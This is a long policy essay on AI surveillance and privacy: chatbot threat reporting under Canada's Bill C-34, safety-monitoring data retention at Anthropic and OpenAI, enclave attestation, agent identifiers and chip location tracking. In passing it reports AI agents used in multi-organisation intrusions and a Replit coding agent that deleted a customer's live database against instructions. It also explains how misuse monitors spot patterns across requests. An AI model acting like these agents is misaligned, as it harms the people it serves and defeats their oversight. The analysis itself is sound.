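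A therapist also knows the patient, while an AI company would be judging hundreds of millions of strangers from text. Most users who mention killing someone are joking, writing fiction or venting. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects in *Everything All At Once* that mandatory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Geist would make companies publish their reporting policies instead.

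Tennessee's reporting law for schools, which led to the arrest of a 13-year-old over a joke, is close to such a duty. Someone who expects to be referred to the police may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

Most of the disagreement is about the threshold for reporting. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge chats in June 2025 and concluded they did not show credible and imminent planning. A law requiring companies to report credible and imminent threats would therefore probably have changed nothing, unless fear of prosecution had led a reviewer to read the chats differently. Only a lower threshold would have produced a report. Supporters of a duty to report should have to say how low they would set it and how many police visits to harmless people they would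 accept. Nobody can estimate the number of such visits well until companies publish what their referrals led to.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 requires

Canada's government took a position close to Geist's in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill does not require companies to report users to the police. Companies would have to publish a digital safety plan that includes the criteria, "if any", by which they decide whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police or another force about a risk of death or serious injury. They would also have to state how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. A later review of the law would consider whether to make notification compulsory.

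The bill does require a chatbot service to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the crisis service must put the user in touch with a human being, so an automated response is not enough. The law firm thinks this duty is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill excludes private messages between people, so these rules would cover a threat typed to ChatGPT but not the same threat sent to a friend.

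Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group, argues in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* that companies would have to monitor everything to find the conversations they must interrupt. That is true in a sense, but a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. The model could recognise a threat and suggest a crisis line without storing the exchange or showing it to anyone. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* appears to read the bill as creating no general duty to search for harmful content.

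Neilson's second argument is harder to answer. The rules are vague, and companies that break them could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A cautious company might therefore keep more conversations to prove that it complied, and pass doubtful cases to the police. The police would then receive private conversations that they would otherwise have needed a judge's permission to get. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's review of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

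As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still in the House of Commons. Members began debating it on 21 October (Geist, *Regulator First, Rules Later*, 2026), and a committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

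Ministers have been less cautious about phone records. A separate lawful access bill, C-22, would let the government require providers to keep metadata they don't collect today. On 2 December the Senate voted 38 to 32 against an amendment that would have prevented this (Geist, 2026, *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate*).

Both bills are openly argued policy, not function creep. But the argument over C-34 has mostly been about banning children under 16 from social media and how to define hate speech, and much less about when a chatbot company should call the police. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by a Digital Safety Commission that does not exist yet.

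The Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. The guidance would not be legally binding, but few companies would want to ignore advice from the body that checks their safety plans and imposes the penalties. Canada could end up with a reporting duty in practice before the review that is supposed to decide whether to have one. That would be function creep in Koops's sense, and the published notification counts might be the first sign of it.

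## Keeping AI conversations for safety review, and reviewing them without keeping them

An AI company can show a conversation to a reviewer, the police or a court only if it has kept a copy. Many businesses therefore want zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that some serious misuse was too hard to catch by checking each request separately and then discarding it. Anthropic withdrew the promise for its most capable models. OpenAI, and later Anthropic, designed systems that check conversations over time while the customer keeps them.

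### Why safety teams want last week's requests

Suppose someone using a company's account asks an AI model to explain a known flaw in a file-sharing program. Three days later, someone on the same account asks how remote-access software reconnects after a computer restarts. The next week, someone on the account asks which events a common security product records, and then how to send a large folder to another server in small pieces. A system administrator could have a good reason to ask any of these questions, but together they resemble preparations to steal data. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

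An invented example shows how much the combination helps. A provider has 100,000 business accounts, of which five belong to attackers and 300 to security teams. All 305 make all four kinds of request in a month. Every other account has a 5% chance of making each kind, independently of the other kinds. If the provider flags every account that makes at least one kind of request, it flags nearly 19,000, and about one in 3,800 belongs to an attacker. If it flags only accounts that make all four, it flags about 306, and about one in 61 belongs to an attacker.

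Nearly all the remaining false alarms come from security teams, because their harmless requests occur in the same combination as attackers' requests. Telling the two groups apart takes more context, which gives the provider a reason to keep more text or let a person read it.

Other kinds of misuse also leave a pattern across requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, or use a stolen password in a way that looks unusual only when compared with the account's normal activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

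A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Software could keep a short note, such as "asked about remote access, 3 March", and discard the conversation. Such notes reveal less, but they are useful only for patterns that the designers thought of in advance. If the full text is kept, a safety team that learns of a new kind of attack can search last month's conversations for it, but someone else could search the same text for employees planning a strike.

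The security argument also doesn't establish how long the retention window should be. Four requests spaced eleven days apart take 33 days, so a 30-day window never contains them all. An attacker can wait longer than any window the company chooses, and the company can cite that as a reason to extend it. Companies can also shorten their windows. Flock Safety, the licence-plate camera company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

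### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a restricted version of the same model, Claude Mythos 5. It considered them capable enough at tasks such as hacking to need extra monitoring, and required businesses that used them to accept data retention of at least 30 days. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement only for older models. In a risk report that August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

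Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected that they could not store confidential material with another company, and Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to find the same patterns while keeping zero data retention. Microsoft was among the early testers.

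Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, so the work probably began before OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of its revenue comes from businesses and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

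Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications. The 30-day minimum remained the default, despite some headlines that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement. The minimum also applied to Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic can change or withdraw the temporary exemption under *Covered Models*, its policy for these models.

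Anthropic also reworded the protections for data it keeps. The June text, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, allowed employees to read a conversation only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or a written request from the customer. Reviewers had to use tools that prevented them from copying or exporting the text. The later text, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, doesn't mention these tools and gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when review can happen. Under both versions, Anthropic limits access to a small group of approved reviewers and records every access in a log the reviewers can't alter.

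The rule on deletion also changed. In June, Anthropic could keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. Under the later text, a flag from an automated system is enough, although the *Covered Models* policy still refers to an investigation. Anthropic's practice may not have changed. But if the looser wording applies, software can extend retention without a person first deciding that there is something to investigate. That would be a small rollback of a safeguard, of the technical kind that Naarttijärvi warned attracts little attention.

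### Inside OpenAI's design

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two ways to store conversations. With zero data retention, conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

Suppose an engineer at a hospital group sends a prompt to an OpenAI model. OpenAI's computers must process the prompt as readable text to answer it, even if OpenAI keeps no copy. The hospital group stores the prompt and response itself, and an automated reviewer then examines them together with related conversations. If the reviewer finds signs of misuse, the hospital group gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, perhaps "cyberattack, high". OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act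 against the account.

This protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption, because OpenAI's software still reads everything. The promise is only that OpenAI's employees do not.

Preventing employees from reading conversations also makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI could restrict the hospital group's account because of a false alarm without being able to check the conversation that triggered it. The hospital group can appeal by sharing the relevant text, but that may disclose the patient records it wanted to protect. Without access to the conversation, OpenAI also has little to put in a police referral.

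Sending the full alert to the customer makes sense if an outsider has stolen an employee's password, but if the customer is planning the attack, the alert warns the attacker. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity. It also offers the system only to eligible customers, which should exclude some obvious criminals but may not exclude a legitimate company with a dishonest security chief.

The signal could also come to carry more information. Ten categories with three levels of severity allow only 30 different alerts, which reveal little about a company with thousands of users. If OpenAI added a label for each employee, an alert for "self-harm, high" would reveal something very private about that employee, even without including any of the conversation. Swedish legislators similarly underestimated how much phone metadata could reveal without the content of the calls.

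Child abuse images are an exception. Because OpenAI has to report apparent cases, it keeps images that its software flags and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention. Few customers would object to that, but OpenAI already has a way to show staff flagged content they otherwise couldn't see, and it could adapt the same procedure if Congress extended the reporting duty to other material.

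OpenAI planned to begin the wider rollout in September and publish a technical white paper that month. Its developer documentation now has a section on zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, so the system is at least part of the product's written terms. The white paper does not appear to have been public by early December, though customers may have received a copy. Without it, outsiders have little basis for judging how OpenAI stops its staff from reading text that its software can read.

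### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The beta covered Anthropic's platform and Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come.

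As in OpenAI's design, software looks for patterns across a customer's stored conversations. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can load this report into the system it uses for other security alerts. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google provides the monitoring, and the data stays within that provider's environment.

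Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers wanted their own people to do the human review, because rules often restrict who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information. Customers also have to provide those reviewers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated company's security team now has to handle the alerts itself.

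"Zero data retention" used to mean that a bank could send a prompt and no copy would exist unless the bank chose to make one. Under the new system, The Stack reports, customers must store data for Anthropic's software to monitor. The provider retains nothing, but the conversations still exist, and the customer decides who can read them.

For the bank's employees, this may be worse than the old arrangement. Their employer now has a searchable archive of what they asked an AI model, and could search it for people who are applying for other jobs or complaining about a manager. Anthropic's access restrictions apply only to its own staff. Employers could already log prompts, and employment or privacy law may limit how they use the logs. But a safety requirement gives employers a reason to build such an archive even if they never wanted one.

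Even the older form of zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers and stores files uploaded through one of its services until the customer deletes them. Willing advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, responses, metadata and safety signals, since a provider can discard the prompts and responses and keep the rest.

### What a secure enclave can prove

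Customers would have less need to trust a provider's staff if they could check which software was reading their data. A secure enclave, like the one that holds Ring's keys, allows part of that check. The processor encrypts and isolates an area of the computer's memory, which normally keeps out even the machine's administrators. Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, discusses this approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on private infrastructure. OpenAI's August announcement did not mention enclaves, so it is unclear whether Private Safety Processing uses them.

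An enclave is most useful with remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what is running in it. Suppose a bank holds the key to its stored conversations and a provider wants to run a misuse detector on them:

1. The provider publishes the detector's code, and the bank computes its fingerprint, an ordinary hash.
2. The provider loads the detector into an enclave.
3. The processor computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
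4. The bank checks the signature and compares the fingerprints. If they match, it sends its key to the enclave, and the detector can read the conversations.

If an employee had secretly added a line of code that copied every conversation to another server, the fingerprint would not match and the bank would withhold its key. Attestation can also support the promise to send out only narrow signals. If the published code can send only a category and a severity, and the fingerprint matches, the bank has good evidence that nothing else is sent.

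The fingerprint check offers much less assurance about what the detector looks for. If the detector is a language model that follows a written list of things to flag, the provider might load the list after the check. Someone could then add "labour organising" to the list without changing the fingerprint. Including the list in the fingerprint would make any addition visible, but a trained classifier has no such list. The bank can confirm that the classifier is the same one as last month, but it can't tell everything the classifier will flag.

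Updates make the check harder to rely on. Attackers change their methods, so the provider has to change the detector, and each new version has a new fingerprint. A bank that receives an update every week will probably start to approve them automatically. Since 2024, Apple has dealt with part of this problem on the servers that run some of its AI features by publishing each software version in a public log. Its phones send data only to servers running a listed version. Researchers can look for suspicious changes on everyone's behalf, although someone still has to decide whether a new category is acceptable.

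Enclaves also depend on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most hackers don't have but the company that owns it does. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and "trust boundaries" (which people and components a customer still has to trust) among the remaining difficulties.

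### When a court stops deletion

A court can order a company to keep conversations it intended to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and argued that people who had used it to get around a paywall might delete the evidence.

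On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but now it had to keep these chats until further notice, even where a privacy law required deletion. The order covered ChatGPT's free version and ordinary paid plans, so it affected hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

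One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang disagreed, because a private company was preserving the data for a limited legal purpose. OpenAI stored the chats separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access them, so the order did not itself expose anyone's chats to the newspapers or the government. But people who had deleted a conversation because it was sensitive could no longer be sure it was gone, and many would not have known that.

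District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. By agreement between the two sides, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but chats already preserved remained available for the case. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample came from logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business, so the case could also affect users who had never deleted a chat.

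The preservation order did not cover business customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI had no conversations of theirs to preserve. Anthropic's 30-day rule removes that protection because it leaves conversations that a court could order the company to preserve. Anthropic's policy also exempts data from deletion when the law requires the company to keep it, so a similar order could extend the 30 days to several years.

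If the customer stores the conversations, such an order would get less from Anthropic or OpenAI, but a court can make the same demand of the customer, as happened with the copies of census returns that American companies had kept. A bank that stores its employees' prompts for Anthropic's software to monitor could have to produce them in an unrelated lawsuit, such as one about discrimination or insider trading. The bank would at least know about the demand and could contest it.

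### What individual users get

The new options are not available to consumers. OpenAI's zero data retention does not apply to ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus or Pro, and Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and developer accounts. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for people on its consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

| Service | Who stores the conversations | Who can review flagged ones |
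|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 for business, by default | Anthropic or a cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers |
| Claude with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI with Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
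| Consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude | OpenAI or Anthropic | Company reviewers |

Retention can also be much longer for consumers. In August 2025 Anthropic decided to keep chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them, and left the period at 30 days for users who refused. The five-year period served model development, so not all the data that AI companies hold about individuals is there because of safety monitoring. But once a company has kept a conversation for training, its safety team can examine it and a court can demand it.

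One practical reason to treat businesses differently is that a business such as a bank has a security team that can investigate an alert, and it often wants to catch whoever is misusing its account. If software flags someone using their own account, alerting only that person would not help against a deliberate attacker. Someone else has to review the conversation, or the AI company has to act on the software's flag alone.

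Bargaining power probably also played a part. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. In 1962, large companies had similarly persuaded Congress to protect their census returns. People who use a chatbot to discuss an illness or a divorce have privacy interests at least as strong as a bank's, but they can't negotiate a contract with the provider.

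A company could still give consumers some of the same protection by deleting unflagged conversations after a fixed period and letting staff see only the flagged part of the rest, with an enclave enforcing both limits. Reviewers could still read some private chats, but far fewer than if the company could read everything it stores.

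## Tracking AI agents and computing hardware

Even an AI company that deletes its conversations on time can't delete the records its models leave elsewhere. When an AI agent books a trip, the airline, hotel and bank each keep a record of what it did. Companies and governments are building ways to link these records to the agent's owner, check who rents large amounts of computing power, and locate the chips that supply it.

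### Identifiers and logs for agents

An agent identifier is a label that ties an agent's actions to the agent and, in some designs, to a responsible person. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how such labels might work in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They also discussed activity logs, which record what an agent receives and does, and real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. They wanted more research on all three rather than a rush to adopt them.

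Suppose several people report that an agent is running a financial scam. Its transactions carry an identifier, which a regulator matches to an "agent card" naming the company that runs the agent. The regulator then asks the company to investigate or shut the agent down. The card needs to name only the company for this to work, but Chan and colleagues list much more information it could contain, including the user's identity, the goals the user gave the agent, and the other people the agent has dealt with.

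Logs could reveal even more. In one week, a woman's agent might look for a one-bedroom flat, open a bank account, redirect her post and ask a lawyer about custody. Each business would see only its own part, but anyone who read the whole log could tell that she was leaving her partner. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human activities, information about them might be "tantamount to information about the users". Agents may be easier to watch than people, because the company running them can already see everything they do.

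Real-time monitoring doesn't require stored logs, since software can block a forbidden payment and keep no record. But some harms take longer to appear. A hiring agent's bias might become clear only when someone compares several years of its decisions, so investigators may want logs that outlast the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest giving most readers only totals or records without names, and having an independent adjudicator approve access to the rest. They also suggest starting with risky tools, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and with businesses before private individuals.

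An identifier can become compulsory in practice without any law. If banks and booking sites turn away unlabelled agents, people will have to use agents from approved companies, however much those companies log. According to He and colleagues, leading vendors of identity software already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. They register each agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation, and let its operator continuously audit what it does.

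### How China splits the owner's identity

China's national scheme hides the owner's identity from businesses but lets the state trace the owner. He et al. described the scheme in July 2026, shortly before its planned public launch. Several of them work for the bodies that run it, so they know it well but have an interest in defending it.

A person first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a facial check. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number instead of the person's name. The center links this number to each agent the person registers and issues the agent a credential. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to prove that it has a verified owner. The service records the call but doesn't learn who the owner is.

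To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the center to hand over the reference number and the ministry to match it to a name. Only the authority sees both records. This is an advantage over the commercial systems, because a hacker or corrupt official at either body would get only one record, and a business has no names to sell or leak.

The protection against the state is much weaker. Nothing technical stops the two bodies from obeying an improper order, and neither notifies the owner, because neither knows that anyone has identified a person. Each may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace, so the split that protects the owner's privacy also makes abuse harder to detect.

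The center can also see which agents share a reference number, so it can build a profile of everything one person has registered. It needs only an answer from the ministry to learn that person's name. Businesses can also combine their records on an agent, because its public identifier is the same everywhere. If an agent makes dental appointments for one household, those records may identify its owner without any help from the government.

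The scheme allows an owner's agents to be cut off without revealing the owner's name. Authorised government agencies can request this, but He and colleagues say it is not settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal. As with the red health codes in Henan, officials could impose a penalty without reading anyone's personal records.

He and colleagues discuss the risk of function creep, in which an authority allowed to trace agents only for serious crimes could later trace them for minor offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. They argue that protocol design can't prevent this, because the protocol doesn't determine which legal orders are valid. If a new law allows tracing over unpaid fines, the same two orders will work without any change to the software. They propose an independent overseer with real powers, time limits on tracing authority, and published counts of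 traces.

They are right that software can't stop the law from changing, but its design still affects how much an expanded law would expose. Giving each agent its own reference number would prevent the center from building profiles, though it would also make it harder to trace and cut off a person's agents. A cryptographic scheme could require several parties to cooperate before anyone could read a name. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but say it would mean rebuilding the national authentication service.

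Registration is voluntary under present law. How voluntary it remains will depend partly on how many services refuse unregistered agents.

### Checking who rents computing power

Training a powerful model or running a huge number of agents takes more hardware than most organisations own, so many rent it from cloud companies. Those companies could identify their largest customers and ask about their safety measures, much as banks check who opens an account. For safety purposes, they need a verified name and a rough idea of the use, but only for very large customers.

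A cloud company could learn far more than that. A few companies dominate the cloud market, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their users would amount to monitoring much of society. Most of those users run online shops, hospital systems or payrolls that have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained powerful AI models. It had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17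 February 2027 to comply. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy, not to make AI safer in general.

If the points are the units that US export rules use, the limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. No private individual is likely to rent that many. But a data centre can't tell which customers are Chinese without checking them all, and a company that wants to hide can split its order among several shell companies. To catch it, the data centre would have to compare customers' owners, payments and usage patterns.

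The limit will also cover smaller customers as chips improve. It takes only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to reach it, and it will take fewer chips of future generations. Like the American threshold for reporting cash transactions, the rule can cover more activity over time without anyone deciding to extend it.

Nvidia has gone further on its own by requiring "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to hand over lists of their customers and how much capacity each needs, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal. This may help catch smugglers, but Nvidia also uses the lists to decide who gets scarce chips. It could also use them to see which AI companies are growing and which are renting from its competitors' customers. Nvidia has not published the requirements, so the limits on using the lists are unclear.

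### Chips that report their location

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. A chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur could reply to a server in Singapore within that time, but if someone had smuggled it to Beijing, the round trip would take more than 40 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could reply for it.

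TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who said the method would identify the country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the research centre CSET's estimate that location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Either level of accuracy is normally enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

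On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the software as free. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check chips on site. The company had previously made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware).

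Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act had not yet become law.

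The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of detecting chips that have been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". The department can choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random, because smugglers could prepare for predictable ones. Random inspections would also reveal less than a continuous stream of data from every chip.

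Industry groups have questioned whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

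Reuters reported that Foster's original plan went beyond tracking chips and would also have stopped unlicensed ones from starting up. Whoever controlled the licences could then have shut down a customer's computers remotely. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a later draft of the bill prohibited disabling chips without due process. It left slowing chips down, or collecting further operating data, for future study. These limits matter more than how accurately chips can be located, because they determine what the government can do with the same connection to the chip.

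### Where a chip is and what it is doing

A chip's location reveals very little about the work it runs. Suppose a clinic in Jakarta rents eight chips in a Malaysian data centre for an agent that answers patients' emails. Four records of the same work could reveal very different things:

| Record | Likely holder | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Nvidia | The chips are in Malaysia |
| Customer list | The data centre, and Nvidia if it asks | The clinic rents eight chips |
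| Power and temperature readings | The data centre or Nvidia | The chips are busiest on weekday mornings |
| Activity log | Whoever runs the agent | Which patients wrote about which illnesses |

Nobody can find a patient from the first record, even if it is accurate to the metre. The fourth record exposes every patient, but an official would have to ask the clinic or the company running the agent for it. Chip location therefore doesn't show what people do with AI, and critics who treat it as surveillance of that activity are mistaken.

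Like the electricity meters in Naperville, power readings from chips can reveal activity through patterns of use, such as whether a company is training a new model or running an old one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips, determines location partly from server telemetry, the operating data that machines send automatically. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that adding location is a minimal change because chips already send data about temperature and power. That is a fair answer to the claim that tracking is impractical, but it also means that other kinds of data would be easy to add.

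An investigator could link these records by tracing a chip's serial number to the server, the server to the clinic, and the clinic to its log. This would be slower if different organisations held the records and the investigator needed a separate legal order for each. Nvidia's demand for customer lists weakens that separation by giving one company both the chip's location and the customer's identity.

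If tracking extended to home computers, a chip's location would reveal where its owner lives. The draft that CSIS described excluded consumer hardware, but there will be pressure to remove that exclusion if models that run on home computers become dangerous.

### What agent incidents show

Recent attacks are a good reason for some kind of tracking. In the operation where an attacker used an AI agent to direct other agents against roughly 50 organisations, each victim could see only its own intruder. If all the agents had carried a common identifier, the victims could have discovered that they had the same attacker, and the company running the model could have cut off every agent at once.

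Attackers won't choose to give their AI agents identifiers. Services could refuse agents without one, though Chan and colleagues note that an agent may be able to pass for a human by using a website the way a person does. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic found them by monitoring its own accounts. The case supports misuse detection by AI companies, including checks on chat content, more than a universal labelling scheme.

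Logs are more useful when an honest user's agent goes wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing. Everyone knew whose agent it was, but the customer needed to find out which commands it had run and whether the data could be restored. A log kept by the customer could show both without a national register.

The strongest case for identifiers involves many agents that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Chan and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation. They later required brokers to report every order to a central database, originally with customers' names and addresses. In February 2025 the regulator dropped the requirement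 to report names, addresses and birth years, but kept a code for each customer. It can still follow one trader's orders across the market and ask the broker for a name. An identifier for AI agents could work the same way.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Tracking agents and chips would still leave most human activity unwatched. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers whether that could be fatal to civilisation. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one so far partly by luck.

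In Bostrom's best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Deterrence would fail because, among billions of people, a few would want to cause mass destruction whatever the consequences. Governments couldn't ban the materials, since everyone would have them. If nobody could undo the discovery, the only remaining protection might be to stop each attempt before it succeeded, which would require watching nearly everyone nearly all the time. Bostrom imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones, while software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour.

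He doesn't claim that such a technology exists or recommend introducing the tags now. He concludes that if the world is vulnerable in this way, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it develops much stronger preventive policing or global governance, depending on the type of threat. He also acknowledges that building the capacity for total surveillance would create a risk of tyranny, even if the builders hoped never to use it.

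Many critics think the risk of tyranny is decisive. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign rivals and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Surveillance strong enough to stop every bomb-maker could also stop every dissident. Bostrom can reply that a lasting tyranny might still be better than extinction. But that reply works only if there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and his urn comparison doesn't show how likely that is. The tyranny could arise whether or not such a technology exists.

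The surveillance would also have to be almost perfect. In the earlier example of a service scanning a billion users, software and human reviewers together missed 190 of the 1,000 people planning violence. Missing that many might be acceptable for ordinary crimes, but it would be catastrophic if each of them could destroy a city. Bostrom's argument therefore gives little support to partial monitoring, which has many of the harms of surveillance but wouldn't provide the protection he has in mind.

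Some researchers think less intrusive surveillance might be enough. Andrew Trask and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, argue that technology can often answer a specific question without revealing other information. Similarly, a sniffer dog can find explosives in one suitcase without anyone opening the others. This could make monitoring much less invasive, but someone would still decide what to search for and could later search for something else.

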